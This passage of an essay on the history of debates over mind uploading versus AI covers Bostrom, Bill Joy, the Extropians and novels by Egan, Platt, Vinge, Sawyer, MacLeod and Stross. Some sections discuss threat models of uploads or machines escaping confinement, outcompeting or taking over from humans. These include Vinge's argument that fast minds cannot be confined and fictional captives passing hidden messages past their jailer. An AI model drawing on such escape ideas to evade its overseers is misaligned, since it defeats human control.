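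Bostrom came closest to addressing this risk when he discussed a person who might create, or turn himself into, a being able to take over the planet. He wrote that the creator must make sure the being has humane inclinations and no psychopathic tendencies. He also wanted the builders of a superintelligence to make a strong case, before running it, that doing so would be safer than the alternatives. An upload who plans to enhance himself is both the creator and the being, so he would be judging his own character. In his answers on the technologies and their risks, Bostrom did not rank uploads and AI by safety.

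### Which should come first

None of these texts recommends developing either uploads or AI first. Bostrom's term for choosing such an order was "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. He wanted vaccines developed before biological weapons, and defences against nanotechnology before nanotechnological weapons. He also recommended pursuing intelligence augmentation vigorously, though he conceded in a footnote that it could make evil people better at achieving their ambitions.

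The nearest passage concerns whether superintelligence or nanotechnology should come first. Bostrom preferred superintelligence, because it could help people build defences against dangerous nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. He added that someone who thinks it "important that we get to superintelligence via uploading rather than through artificial intelligence" might prefer nanotechnology first, because it would make uploading much easier.

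Bostrom therefore recognised that somebody might prefer uploads to AI strongly enough to change the order in which other technologies should arrive. He did not say that he held this preference, or why anyone should. In the 2003 FAQ he repeated the recommendation to develop superintelligence before nanotechnology but left out the exception.

His general rule was to maximise the probability of "an okay outcome", one without an existential disaster. By that rule, people should wait for uploads only if waiting makes an okay outcome more likely, even counting the wars and other disasters that could happen in the meantime. He gave no estimates for this comparison.

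The rule also depends on whether delay is itself a disaster. Bostrom observed that if a good future has to include most people then alive, even a smooth transition eighty years later would come too late, unless medicine or cryonics had kept them from dying. In the FAQ he put the number of deaths at 150,000 a day. Anyone who wanted to hold back AI until uploading was ready would have to weigh those deaths against the safety of everyone who might live later. Bostrom did not try to settle that question in the 2002 paper.

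## Bill Joy's objection that uploading loses humanity

Bill Joy feared that becoming posthuman would be a catastrophe, whereas Bostrom counted it as a catastrophe if people never did. Joy discusses uploading in only a few sentences of his April 2000 *Wired* essay, but they challenge the hope behind most of the period's optimism, that a person could move into a machine and keep what made life worth living.

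Joy was an unlikely opponent of technology, since he had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and helped design three microprocessors. He dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar after a conference. Kurzweil was telling the philosopher John Searle that people were going to become robots or fuse with them, and Searle was answering that robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had always thought of such robots as science fiction, and it disturbed him to hear someone he respected argue that they were a near-term possibility. Kurzweil gave him part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which made him more uneasy.

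### Two dreams of robotics

Joy described two dreams of robotics. In one, intelligent machines do our work and we live at leisure. In the other, we gradually replace ourselves with machinery and achieve near immortality by "downloading our consciousnesses". He did not dismiss either as impossible. He expected computers in 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought would be enough for what Kurzweil and Moravec envisioned. On Kurzweil's curve, $1,000 bought about 2.5 billion calculations a second in 2000, so a millionfold increase would give 2.5 × 10¹⁵. That is 25 times Moravec's 1998 estimate for the brain but an eighth of Kurzweil's.

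Joy objected to downloading because he doubted that people who did it would be "ourselves or even human". He thought it much more likely that they would exist in a way we could not recognise as human, that "the robots would in no sense be our children", and that our humanity would be lost.

He may have meant that the person would not survive:

1. Downloading makes you nearly immortal only if you are the one who lives on in the machine.
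2. The mind in the machine probably would not be you.
3. Therefore downloading probably would not save your life.

Or he may have meant that the person would survive but lose something more important:

1. What is valuable in being human depends on living in something like a human way.
2. A mind in a machine would not live in anything like a human way.
3. Therefore downloading could destroy what is valuable in being human, even if the person survived.

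Joy's text mainly supports the argument about humanity. His only reason was that a robotic existence would be unlike a human one, which concerns how downloaded people would live, not who they would be. Even the word "ourselves" fits this reading, since we say that someone who has changed badly is not himself. Joy did not discuss duplicates, gaps in consciousness or an original who outlives the scan, which are the cases that make people doubt they would survive.

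Others, including at least one transhumanist, have also argued that people would not survive uploading. Patrick Hopkins, a philosophy professor at Millsaps College, later concluded that it would not preserve personal identity. According to The New Atlantis, he thought that people who hope to transfer a mind treat it as separate from the body, although they claim to be materialists. This criticism would not have embarrassed Moravec, who had called his 1986 essay "Dualism Through Reductionism".

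### What Joy thought people would lose

Joy ended his essay with a scene from the film *Manhattan* in which Woody Allen's character lists the things that make life worth living, from Groucho Marx to his girlfriend's face. Joy never defined humanity, but he wrote that we find its essence in caring for such things. He also admired the French writer Jacques Attali's idea of a utopia of fraternity, in which each person's happiness depends on the happiness of others, and preferred it to a utopia of endless life. He therefore seems to have mainly feared losing the capacity to care about particular people and things.

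Joy did not explain why a mind in a computer would stop caring. In the optimists' stories, new uploads care as much as they did before. Kurzweil's Winston, for example, stays friends with Nellie after his body has died. But Moravec expected uploads to trade memories until most of what they remembered had happened to somebody else, and he thought competition would eventually leave nothing human in them. Joy's claim that a downloaded mind would not live like a human is therefore doubtful for the first years after uploading but quite likely for the distant future. Joy and Moravec disagreed more about whether to regret that distant future than about what it would be like.

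Danny Hillis, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, was more relaxed, telling Joy over dinner that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Kurzweil's book quotes him as saying that he was as fond of his body as anyone, but would take a silicon one if it let him live to 200. Hillis was probably right that people would adapt, but that would not show that they had lost nothing, because a man who slowly stops caring about his friends won't miss them.

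Joy had read a similar idea in a passage that Kurzweil quoted from Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Kaczynski predicted that people made useless by machines might be engineered to be happy but would have the status of domestic animals. Joy condemned Kaczynski's murders but saw some merit in his reasoning.

The remark about children is too strong. A machine that runs a scan of a woman's brain has her memories and may love her daughter, so in at least one sense it carries on her life. A robot that engineers design from scratch inherits much less. Joy began by asking about people who download themselves, then answered with a claim about robots. That June, Hal Finney, the regular on the Extropians' list who had debated Hanson about wages, complained that Joy had lumped together biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI, although they pose very different threats. Joy made a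 similar mistake within robotics by treating uploaded people and newly designed robots as the same thing.

### From lost humanity to relinquishment

Uploading was a small part of Joy's case. He was most worried that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could all produce things that copy themselves. He wrote that a bomb explodes once, but "one bot can become many". He also expected these technologies to require little more than knowledge, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information. A small group, or one angry biologist, might then be able to kill on a scale that only governments had managed before.

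Uploading fits this description only in part. Scanning the first brain would require a large laboratory, so a lone fanatic could not do it. But once an upload existed, anyone with the file and a suitable computer could make more. Joy did not make this argument, though he did repeat Moravec's warning about transformed humans. He also wrote that people should not pursue near immortality without considering "the commensurate increase in the risk of extinction", a safety claim that counts against uploading. However, he was comparing the pursuit of immortality with doing without it, and never asked whether uploads would be more or less dangerous than designed machines.

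Moravec and Kurzweil agreed with Joy that machines would surpass people, but their forecasts were hopeful for individuals because a person could keep up by becoming a machine too. If Joy was right that downloading loses our humanity, people could not survive as humans this way, because a world full of uploads would also have no human beings in it.

Joy considered two other escapes and rejected both. Some people proposed spreading into space as quickly as possible, but he asked who would take responsibility for the majority who stayed on Earth, and he suspected the dangers would follow the emigrants. Drexler had proposed an active shield of nanomachines, a kind of immune system for the living world. Joy replied that such a shield might attack the living world, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. He thought defences against robots and engineered organisms would come too late and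 be at least as dangerous as the threats they were meant to stop.

That left relinquishment, Joy's proposal to hold back the most dangerous technologies by restricting some kinds of research. His conclusion depends on ruling out downloading, though he did not mention it when he listed the alternatives he had rejected. Someone who believes that uploads remain human has one more way to survive a plague or a race of superior robots. They might still side with Joy if they expected uploading to arrive too late, or to save only the few who could afford it.

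Joy's main precedent was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally. Its government had realised that such weapons would take enormous effort to create but would then be easy for rogue nations and terrorists to copy. A treaty against biological weapons followed in 1972, and one against chemical weapons in 1993. Joy admitted that the new technologies would be harder to police, because companies were developing them for sale and inspectors would have to intrude on trade secrets and private lives. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it.

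In Joy's view, verification gets harder the more forbidden work resembles legitimate work. By that standard, a ban on uploading would be hard to verify. A laboratory that maps brains to understand Parkinson's disease collects much of the information that a laboratory trying to copy a person would want, and an inspector might find the same microscopes and tissue slices in both. Joy did not say which brain research he would stop. A ban on only the last step, running a scanned human brain on a computer, would be easier to define, but most of the necessary knowledge would already exist by then.

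### Kurzweil and More defend the research

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, agreed with much of Joy's diagnosis but objected to his remedy of giving up the dangerous technologies. He said he had helped bring these dangers to Joy's attention and often ended up defending him against critics who thought the technologies impossible. He argued that nanotechnology was the result of countless efforts to make things smaller, so nobody could cancel it as a single project. Giving it up would be "economic suicide", and a ban would drive the work underground, where terrorists might be the only people with the relevant expertise.

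Kurzweil wanted "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. Engineers would agree not to build machines that can reproduce in a natural environment. They would also adopt Merkle's broadcast architecture, in which a machine has to get the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server. Kurzweil pointed to computer viruses, whose harm he thought was less than a thousandth of the benefit of computers and networks. He expected people to respond far more vigorously to anything that could kill on a large scale. But people have improved their defences against computer viruses by surviving many attacks, and average damage is a poor guide to the danger of a technology whose first serious failure they might not survive.

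His specific proposals concerned nanobots and other things that replicate. He listed robots more intelligent than people among the perils Joy had described, but offered no safeguard designed for them. He did not mention uploading, merging with machines or the loss of humanity, so his reply did not answer Joy's question about downloading, which his own book had prompted.

Max More had replied for the Extropians in May, in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000). As a philosopher, he found Joy's comments on losing our humanity "frustratingly offhand", and he said he would address them in a separate response. In this one he argued that relinquishment was unworkable and unethical.

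More thought Joy's policy was unworkable because six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that offered them wealth, medicine and weapons. They had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are frightening and comparatively easy to detect. If only responsible countries gave up the research, they would disarm themselves and leave the power to people "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He also thought the policy was unethical because billions of people were ill or hungry, and some were already regaining their hearing or sight through implants. He called ageing and death a "serial extinction" of humanity, one person at a time. These are serious objections to Joy's policy, but they don't show that a person would still be human after moving into a computer.

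More also wrongly criticised Joy for never discussing Kurzweil's scenario, in which people gradually add technology to themselves. Joy's second dream of robotics is exactly that scenario, and he credited Kurzweil with describing it. So More had put off answering the one passage in which Joy challenged the future More preferred.

More, the leader of the Extropians, rejected what he called Moravec's "apartheid of human and machine" and proposed that people absorb new computing technology into their organisations and their bodies. He argued that the faster and more continuously they did so, the smaller the risk that technology would run away from them, because there would be no opposing sides. This is a safety argument for merging with machines, not specifically for uploading. It works only if people can absorb the technology as fast as others use it to build independent AI. More conceded that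 less careful developers would ignore any guidelines, and he wanted more thought about how to limit a runaway AI.

More also hoped to use technology to "debug human nature" by learning how emotions work and removing our evolved destructiveness. That would partly address Vinge's worry about amplified humans, but only if cruel or ambitious people agreed to the change.

More also appealed to Nietzsche, whose prophet Zarathustra asks how man shall be overcome while cautious people ask how to preserve him. More found mere survival inadequate. He wrote that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, it would not be the most ethical choice for people who value unrestricted knowledge and progress. On this view, Joy was right that humanity as he knew it might disappear, but wrong to think that this settled the matter. That answer may satisfy an admirer of Nietzsche, but it leaves open whether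 the ordinary attachments Joy wanted to keep would survive the change.

Yudkowsky took Joy's warnings more seriously than some other Extropians did. In February 2001, when a member of the list suggested that Joy had lost his mind, Yudkowsky answered that Joy was "perfectly right" that evil advances along with technology. Yudkowsky thought the threats Joy described were more or less real but his remedies were unworkable. He compared Joy to someone who would run around in circles if aliens landed, while the Men in Black calmly asked them for their passports. He did not discuss uploading in the message.

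The wider public was more sympathetic to Joy. *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a message to the list, reports that the magazine printed about ten pages of responses from 85 readers in July. The writer had expected attacks on Joy and was disappointed that most of the responses were favourable.

### Meat or metal

In *The Future Doesn't Need Us*, Smith (2000) told the Extropians on 13 March that Joy's article was thoughtful and "quite anti-extropian", because Joy thought the end of humanity could and should be prevented. Smith expected an overwhelming majority of people to agree with Joy once they understood the issues.

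A reply posted the same day distinguished two meanings of "the end of humanity": the end of people who are biologically and mentally like those of the past, and the end of all minds that bear any resemblance to ours. Extropians would oppose a biotechnology accident that killed everyone, or runaway nanomachines that turned the world into mindless goo. But they accepted that people might change a great deal over the next century and even become entirely nonbiological. The writer recognised that many people would think this no better than extinction.

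The archive's copy of this message is missing its author's name, but he was almost certainly Hal Finney. The writer promised to look for Joy's article, and the next day an unsigned message in the same style discussed it. Hanson quoted what appears to be that second message and attributed it to Finney. In the quoted message, Finney said he had now read the article and was unhappy with it, partly because it was a "one sided polemic". He defended the same view of Moravec's mind children in later messages that carry his name.

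Finney's distinction clarifies Joy's objection but does not answer it. If an upload thinks, remembers and cares much as a person does, uploading ends only biological humanity, and Joy has to explain why that is so bad. But Joy doubted that uploads would resemble people in these ways at all. The Extropians needed a reason to believe that uploads would keep resembling people, and Finney's message contains none.

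Finney came closer to answering Joy's remark about children in January 2001, after another member had mentioned Joy's fears. He wrote that it doesn't much matter whether our descendants are "meat or metal". Most people accept that they will die and their children will live on, so he asked why they should be horrified if their machines live on instead. He argued that honouring the offspring of our bodies while fearing those of our minds would require us to love our bodies and hate our minds.

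Finney's argument overlooks why parents can be content to leave the world to their children. A child is born with the capacity to love, grieve and laugh, and parents do not have to design it. A bridge is also a product of the mind, but nobody would be consoled to know that bridges would outlast us. Robots would be more like children than like bridges only if they had feelings and attachments worth continuing. The comparison with children fits uploads best, because they would start with a particular person's attachments, but Finney and Joy both considered it only for robots.

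In November 2000 Finney had also puzzled over the title of Joy's article. He thought it would make sense if Joy meant that our mind children could carry on the human legacy without us, but added that Joy never makes this point. Joy had denied it in the passage about downloading. In reply to Finney's message about meat and metal, Jim Fehlinger wrote that Moravec's own book *Robot* paints "some pretty scary pictures", including the plan to exile transformed humans to space.

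In *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, Toth-Fejel (2000), an engineer who had worked on AI and self-replicating machines, challenged the assumption that being human depends on DNA and wet chemistry. He thought an atom-for-atom copy of a person would be just as human as a clone or a baby conceived in a laboratory. That is hard to deny, but such a copy would still be made of flesh, whereas an upload would keep only the organisation of the brain. The example therefore doesn't show that an upload would be human, or that the copy would be the same person as the original.

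In a further, more promising objection, Toth-Fejel accused Kaczynski, and Joy for accepting his premises, of measuring people by what they do. Toth-Fejel held that human beings have worth simply by existing, so nobody becomes worthless because a machine works better. If uploads are people, then on this view they have the same worth, however strangely they live. But Joy could still regret it if they no longer cared for one another, since a person can keep their full worth and still lose most of what made their life good.

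The Extropians also discussed whether an upload would have to change beyond recognition. In early May 2000 they were reading an essay in which Moravec wrote that long-term survival requires "change in directions not of your own choosing". Hanson quoted Finney's objection that some species have hardly changed in hundreds of millions of years, while others are less than a million years old. He suggested that there might likewise be a place for minds that were "wedded to their past", and that minds that didn't adapt would stagnate rather than die.

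Finney's answer to Moravec is also the best reply to Joy, because it allows an upload to stay human for as long as it likes. But ancient species survive only where newer ones cannot easily displace them. An upload who refused to change while living among Moravec's more efficient minds would need enough property to pay for its computer, and laws that its cleverer neighbours continued to respect.

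## The dangers of uploading in fiction, 1990–2004

Finney's upload, who stays human for as long as it likes, needs property and laws to protect it. Several novelists of the period imagined uploads who had neither, including copies who were kidnapped or went bankrupt. These novelists sometimes described a danger before the essayists discussed it.

Charles Platt published one of these novels in 1991 and interviewed Moravec for *Wired* in 1995. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Platt, Charles*, he thought that American science fiction had a mission to tell the truth about the future, and later lamented that it had given this up. Fiction can do part of that job, because a novelist who follows an upload through a whole day has to decide things an essayist can leave out, such as who pays for the computer, who can switch it off and what the upload remembers. A good story can therefore show that a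 danger is consistent with its author's other assumptions, or draw attention to a problem that others have overlooked. It can't show that the danger is likely, because the author chooses what happens and needs something to go wrong to have much of a plot.

In Greg Egan's *Permutation City* (1994), the characters launch a simulated universe to live in forever, relying on a theory that every consistent world already exists. Shalizi questioned the plot's consistency in his 1998 review, *Simulated Leibniz*, pointing out that if the theory is true, their universe exists whether or not they launch it. He admired the book and thought Egan's storytelling was strong enough to carry the plot despite this problem.

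### Captivity and ownership

Platt set *The Silicon Man* (1991) in 2030. FBI agent James Bayley investigates LifeScan, a government-funded project to create AI for military use. Publishers Weekly's *The Silicon Man & Protektor* (2015) explains that the research team has gone rogue and is pursuing a far more ambitious goal, uploading. To stop Bayley from reporting back, the researchers kill him in a staged car crash and make him their first test subject, according to Barnes & Noble's page on *The Silicon Man*.

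Bayley learns that his captors copied his brain without knowing how some of it works. Another character compares this to recording music without understanding harmony. Hanson made the same point three years later when he compared uploading to porting software, but he used it to explain why uploads might come before AI. In Platt's novel, the point also explains why a kidnapping can succeed, since the captors need neither Bayley's consent nor any understanding of his mind.

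The media scholar Paul Levinson, reviewing the novel in 1993, asked whether ending a person's bodily life in this way would be murder if involuntary and suicide if voluntary. A believer in pattern identity might call it kidnapping, because Bayley is still alive. Dery, who interviewed Moravec in 1993, called the novel unforgettable and wrote that he was haunted by Bayley's realisation that he would never again hold his wife and child in arms of flesh.

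Levinson also noticed that Platt's uploads, which the novel calls "infomorphs", cannot repair or alter the computer they run on. They depend on people outside, and whoever owns the hardware can decide what happens to them. An upload is therefore a captive unless the law or a friend prevents it. Near the end of the novel, the infomorphs gain some control over the physical world and can rent vehicles to carry their minds around. That frees them, but people outside can no longer rely on being able to switch them off.

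In Vinge's "The Cookie Monster" (2003), the characters don't know at first that they are captives. Dixie Mae Leigh has just started a customer support job at a technology company when she receives an insulting e-mail. She and a colleague follow clues in it across the campus and meet a graduate student called Ellen, then a second Ellen. They conclude that a computer is simulating them all. A professor called Gerry Reich is involved in every project on the campus, and the same people have been working through the same short period repeatedly for centuries of subjective time.

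Hanson warned in 1994 that pirates might torture stolen copies into working as slaves. Vinge's captives work without torture because they think they have ordinary jobs. An employee who believes she has just started is keen to do well and expects wages at the end of the month, which she never reaches.

Restarting the simulation also weakens Vinge's own 1993 argument that nobody could confine a fast mind. That argument relied on the prisoner having years to think, but Dixie Mae and the others forget everything at the end of each run, so they can't build on their earlier thinking, even over centuries of runs. Their way around this is a "cookie", a file their jailer has overlooked, in which each run leaves messages for the next. Dixie Mae wrote the e-mail herself, and made it as offensive as she could so that every later version of her would be angry enough to investigate. She can't free anyone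 at the end of the story, but the captives hope that the messages will let a later run do so.

In Egan's short story "A Kidnapping" (1995), criminals demand a ransom from a man for a digital copy of his wife, who is safe and well. Nobody has scanned her brain. The criminals built the copy from his memories of her, using a scan of his brain. He doesn't know how real the copy is, but he eventually pays. Hanson had suggested that uploads might rig their skulls to self-destruct if anyone broke in, but such a precaution would not have helped the wife, because the criminals made the copy without access to her brain.

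### Despair and self-editing

*Permutation City* (Egan, 1994) begins with Paul Durham waking in a bedroom in June 2045 and remembering that he is a "Copy", the novel's word for an upload. The original Durham is outside the simulation, using him for research. Durham has made four earlier Copies, and each ended its own existence within fifteen minutes of waking. Every Copy has an emergency menu with a cartoon parachute that lets it do this. The fifth Copy finds a polite note from the original, and when he pulls the parachute's lever it comes off in his hand, because the original has illegally disabled it.

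The Copies in Greg Egan's *Permutation City* (1994) can shut themselves down, but they have no right to. They aren't legally human, and international software standards require the option for purely technical reasons. Durham, a Copy, also suspects that if he cut his wrists, his original would let him die and then run him again without the knife. The original had already rerun the earlier Copies hundreds of times with different surroundings, looking for something that would make them want to stay.

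Hanson expected that an upload with no connection to the world, or a poor model of a brain, would probably go mad or attempt suicide. Durham's distress has a different cause. His simulated body is accurate enough for coffee to make him alert, and he has a flawless view of Sydney, but he can't bear that another man is living in his apartment, spending his money and sleeping with his girlfriend. He also runs seventeen times slower than a brain, so a year outside passes in about three weeks of his time.

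In the novel, 15 per cent of the Copies of old and dying people choose to stop running, usually within hours. Every Copy of a young, healthy person has done so. Egan made these figures up, so they are no guide to how real uploads would behave, but they fit his explanation that the Copy of a dying person has no better life outside to envy. If he is right, a scan that leaves the original unharmed, which Kurzweil presented as an advantage, may be much harder on the copy than one that destroys the brain.

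Egan also found a weakness in the idea that an original can consent for its copy. Hanson's contract lawyer agrees to make a copy if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. Durham prepared carefully and agreed to be copied five times. But he was secretly comforted that one version of him would stay outside with nothing to fear, so he never really imagined being the copy. Hanson's lawyer might make the same mistake when consenting for a thousand copies.

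According to SuperSummary's *Permutation City*, the novel later reveals that the fifth Copy was really the original Durham, whose partner had arranged for him to enter the simulation without his recent memories so that he would experience what his Copies had gone through. His biological brain was working properly, but he despaired because of what he believed about his situation. This suggests that better engineering alone would not have saved the earlier Copies.

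A Copy who does want to live can edit its own mind to make itself content. Peer, who died in a climbing accident, does this by moving from one artificial enthusiasm to another. At one stage he is so happy turning table legs on a lathe that he has made more than 160,000 of them. Moravec had expected uploads to turn down their boredom so that they could use their extra time well. Peer has turned his down, and so no longer has the feeling that might have made him stop.

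Another Copy, a rich banker called Thomas Riemann, killed a young woman in 1985 and has never confessed. He ends up sealed in a private world, reliving versions of the murder in an endless loop. Vinge had written in 1993 that a mind living for thousands of years without growing would come to resemble a repeating tape. Riemann's loop comes from guilt instead, and no outsider can reach him to interrupt it. Peer and Riemann are dangers only to themselves, which an economist would miss by counting only how much uploads produced or whether they rebelled.

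### Altered copies that turn on people

In Robert Sawyer's *The Terminal Experiment* (1995), the editing becomes dangerous to other people. Peter Hobson, a biomedical engineer in Toronto, wants to know what immortality and life after death would be like. He and a friend who works on AI make three electronic copies of his mind. They strip the first of everything connected with having a body and the second of all knowledge of ageing and death, and leave the third unaltered as a control. The copies escape into the computer network, and one of them arranges the murder of a man who has had an affair with Hobson's wife.

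Much of the suspense comes from working out which copy committed the murder, and the answer matters for the safety of uploading. If an edited copy is guilty, the lesson might be to leave uploads as they are. If the unedited control is guilty, an ordinary man's mind turned to murder once it could act without being seen or caught. In either case the motive was Hobson's own. He had good reason to be angry with the victim but, as a man with a body, a career and a fear of prison, he hadn't killed him.

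Four years later, den Otter told the Extropians that an upload could protect himself from insanity by trying changes on copies first. Hobson runs roughly this experiment in Sawyer's novel, which shows how it could fail. Testing is safe only if the copies cannot escape, and Hobson's copies know everything he knew about computers. Yudkowsky's warning that an edited upload might go destructively insane also came after the novel.

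A year before Sawyer's book appeared, Hanson had asked which copies the law should punish when one of them commits a crime, and suggested holding all of them responsible. Families of copies could then buy insurance against one another's fines. This would give each copy a reason to watch the rest, but it would also make Hobson liable for a murder that he didn't order, committed by a mind that he can't find.

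### Uploads who become a hostile power

Ken MacLeod's *The Stone Canal* (1996) includes both enslaved uploads and uploads who have become much more than human. Jonathan Wilde, an anarchist who dies on Earth in the twenty-first century, wakes as the mind of a construction robot near Jupiter. He and other copies of dead people labour on a vast engineering project alongside much faster minds called the "fast folk". In *The Cassini Division* (1998), set centuries later, the fast folk's successors occupy Jupiter. Viruses from Jupiter have made electronic computers unsafe throughout the inner solar system, so people have gone back to other kinds of machinery.

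The heroine, Ellen May Ngwethu, belongs to the force that guards humanity against Jupiter's inhabitants. She wants to bombard the planet with comets before they can do anything worse. She doesn't believe that a mind running on a computer is conscious, so she doesn't think this would kill anyone, but if she is wrong, she is planning genocide. Searle's doubts about whether a program could understand anything had seemed to bear mainly on whether to upload yourself, but MacLeod shows how they could also be used to justify a military attack.

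Moravec warned in 1993 that a transformed human might be seriously dangerous, and he proposed sending such people into space. The following year, Hanson suggested that banishing uploads "into space, the seas, or the attic" might be unwise, because groups that live apart fight more often. MacLeod's future resembles the one Moravec proposed, with the conflict Hanson warned about. Its humans and uploads have hardly any contact, so neither side can easily find out what the other wants. The uploads on Jupiter also think faster, which makes this worse, because they might change completely before anybody can check whether they have kept a promise.

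The selfish upload Bostrom described in 2002 is a single person, and one could imagine choosing someone kinder to upload. When *The Cassini Division* takes place, the character of the first uploads hardly matters, because their successors have had centuries to become something else.

### Inequality and cheap bodies

*Permutation City* also describes an economy in which Copies must pay for computing power, which goes to the highest bidder on a world market. Rich Copies have trust funds that own their computers, while poor ones move to wherever processing is cheapest and run more slowly. A Copy who can't pay at all is stored as a frozen file until prices fall. Copies who run very slowly can't hold jobs, so they can't earn the money to run faster. Poor Copies meet in "Slow Clubs", where everyone agrees to match the speed of the slowest person present.

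Hanson expected differences in speed to produce strong social hierarchies, in which some uploads might be like gods to others. His poor uploads work for low wages, while Egan's are poor because they can't get work. Egan's kind of poverty may be more stable, since no employer has a reason to end it.

In Richard Morgan's *Altered Carbon* (2002), set in the 25th century, nearly everyone has a device at the base of the skull that records the mind, and a technician can install the record in another body, or "sleeve". Most people can rarely afford a new body and have to grow old again each time. Laurens Bancroft, who is more than 300 years old, owns clones of himself and has his mind backed up every 48 hours. When somebody shoots him through the head, he wakes in a clone and hires a detective, Takeshi Kovacs, to find out who did it. Kovacs is a prisoner whom Bancroft has leased, and his mind has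 been installed in the body of a policeman whose own mind is in storage as a punishment.

The law in Morgan's world treats destroying a body as "organic damage", a lesser crime than destroying the recorded mind. This follows from pattern identity, and recalls Moravec's view that killing one of two identical travellers on arrival is not murder. Morgan's characters apply something like that principle to people who can't afford a replacement, or whose replacement is a stranger's worn-out body. Torture is also easier, because an interrogator can run a prisoner's mind in a simulation and kill him there repeatedly.

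Hanson had mentioned that backups would give near immortality to those who could afford it, and Filiss worried about rich people who never left their wealth to anyone. Morgan added a reason to expect the rich to become crueller. His character Bancroft has outlived the consequences of most of what he has done and regards ordinary people as temporary. Longer lives might still make people wiser and less reckless, as Max More had hoped, if everyone had them.

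### Minds that machines outcompete

Charles Stross published the nine stories that became *Accelerando* between 2001 and 2004. In the first, "Lobsters", uploaded spiny lobsters want to get away from human beings, and the hero helps them find work in space, out of people's reach. Kurzweil had used living neurons from spiny lobsters as evidence that electronic neurons would work.

By the later stories, automated companies and minds that have edited themselves run an economy too complicated for anything like a human to take part in. An uploaded person can join only by changing so much that little of the person would remain. These companies and minds take the inner planets apart to build computers. People who want to remain recognisable, with or without biological bodies, retreat to Saturn and later have to consider leaving there too.

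Moravec had described this market in 1992, when he compared an upload to a diver in a heavy suit among dolphins. Bostrom's unconscious outsourcers appeared in the same year as the last of Stross's stories. In Stross's stories, people who refuse to compete become refugees, who live comfortably as long as nobody more efficient needs the matter their homes are made of.

Vinge (2005) listed Stross's *Accelerando*, along with books by Kurzweil and Moravec, as an example of a soft takeoff. But when he said there were many reasons to be hopeful about a soft takeoff, he referred his audience only to Kurzweil and Moravec. He was right to leave Stross out, because the family at the centre of the stories loses the inner solar system even though its members are unusually clever and well informed and have decades to notice what is happening.

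### What the essayists had already seen

| Danger | Fiction | Essays and list messages |
|---|---|---|
| Captivity | *The Silicon Man*, 1991; "The Cookie Monster", 2003 | Hanson, 1994 |
| Despair | *Permutation City*, 1994 | Hanson, 1994, about isolated or faulty uploads |
| Self-editing | *Permutation City*, 1994 | Moravec, 1988, as a benefit; Yudkowsky, 1999, as a danger |
| Murderous copies | *The Terminal Experiment*, 1995 | Hanson, 1994, on whom to punish |
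| A hostile power | *The Stone Canal*, 1996; *The Cassini Division*, 1998 | Moravec, 1993; Hanson, 1994 |
| Inequality | *Permutation City*, 1994; *Altered Carbon*, 2002 | Hanson, 1994 |
| Automated successors | The *Accelerando* stories, 2001–2004 | Moravec, 1992; Bostrom, 2004 |

Some of these writers read one another. Hanson cited *The Silicon Man* in 1994, though only as a fictional account of how one might take a brain apart and model it. He gave no source for his warning about pirates, so it may or may not have come from Platt. Hanson also thanked Vinge and Moravec for comments on drafts of the article. Vinge had therefore probably come across the idea of enslaved copies at least nine years before he published "The Cookie Monster", though he may not have got it from Hanson.

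Readers did not always discuss the dangers a novel depicted. In April 2000, a member of the Extropians' list who had just finished *Permutation City* asked what others thought of its theory that every consistent world exists. Sandberg replied that he liked one version of the theory and that the only real test would be to launch such a universe, but he did not mention the novel's man with the broken parachute.

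The simulated universe in Egan's *Permutation City* includes a planet where intelligent creatures evolve from microbes over three billion years. Egan later wrote that he most regretted his uncritical treatment of this, because he had realised that evolving intelligent life this way would involve immense suffering and that anyone who did it would be "utterly morally bankrupt". In the list's 2002 debate, Leitl expected human-level AI to come only from a simulated evolution of this kind. He worried about what the resulting AI might do to people, but Egan's concern about suffering during the evolution also applies to his forecast.

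Platt, Vinge and Egan wrote more about how people might mistreat uploads, while essayists who compared uploads with AI mostly worried about the danger each posed to humanity. Mistreatment matters to anyone who wants uploads developed before AI for safety reasons. A company could make an upload harmless by keeping it ignorant, resetting it every evening and holding the only key to its computer, but it would be protecting other people by enslaving someone.

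### A stable society of uploads

Egan's later novel *Diaspora* (1997) is the period's main favourable portrayal of uploading. It begins in 2975, when most of humanity lives as software in communities called polises. Gleisners are software minds in robot bodies, and a minority of people remain biological. The polises have existed for about nine centuries without enslaving one another or attacking the biological people on Earth.

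Egan gave the citizens of his polises several advantages that Durham's Copies lacked. Citizens have full legal rights. Their computers are hidden and have backups around the solar system, so no hardware owner can switch them off. Each polis has a charter that sets out its aims, and a citizen who comes to dislike the charter can move to another polis. Citizens can think about 800 times faster than a biological person, but they can slow down to talk to one, which removes much of the isolation that Hanson's fast uploads would suffer.

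The most important condition is that they want very little. A virtual world can be as large and interesting as its inhabitants like while using hardly any matter or energy. The citizens look down on colonising the galaxy as fit for "bacteria with spaceships". The gleisners do want to travel, but they live in space and seem to have agreed long ago to leave the Earth to biological life.

Hanson and Bostrom would both have asked what happens if one polis stops limiting its copying. A polis that copied itself as fast as it could would soon outnumber the others, even if they held it in contempt. Such copying is possible in the novel, since the polis that sets out to explore the stars makes a thousand clones of itself. Egan relied on a shared culture to keep copying within limits, similar to the self-enforcing moral code that Bostrom later listed among the powers able to control evolution. The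 novel shows that such a culture would be enough if it lasted, but gives no reason to expect it to arise or to survive for nine hundred years.

Self-editing remains a danger even here. When a burst of gamma rays from two colliding stars is about to strike the Earth, two citizens, Yatima and Inoshiro, go to warn the biological people. Many suspect a plot to force everyone to upload. The burst destroys the atmosphere, and the citizens spend years offering to upload the survivors. Inoshiro, distressed by the deaths, installs self-reinforcing beliefs that remove any concern for the physical world. Yatima later tries to talk Inoshiro out of them and fails, because the beliefs have also removed any wish to give them up.

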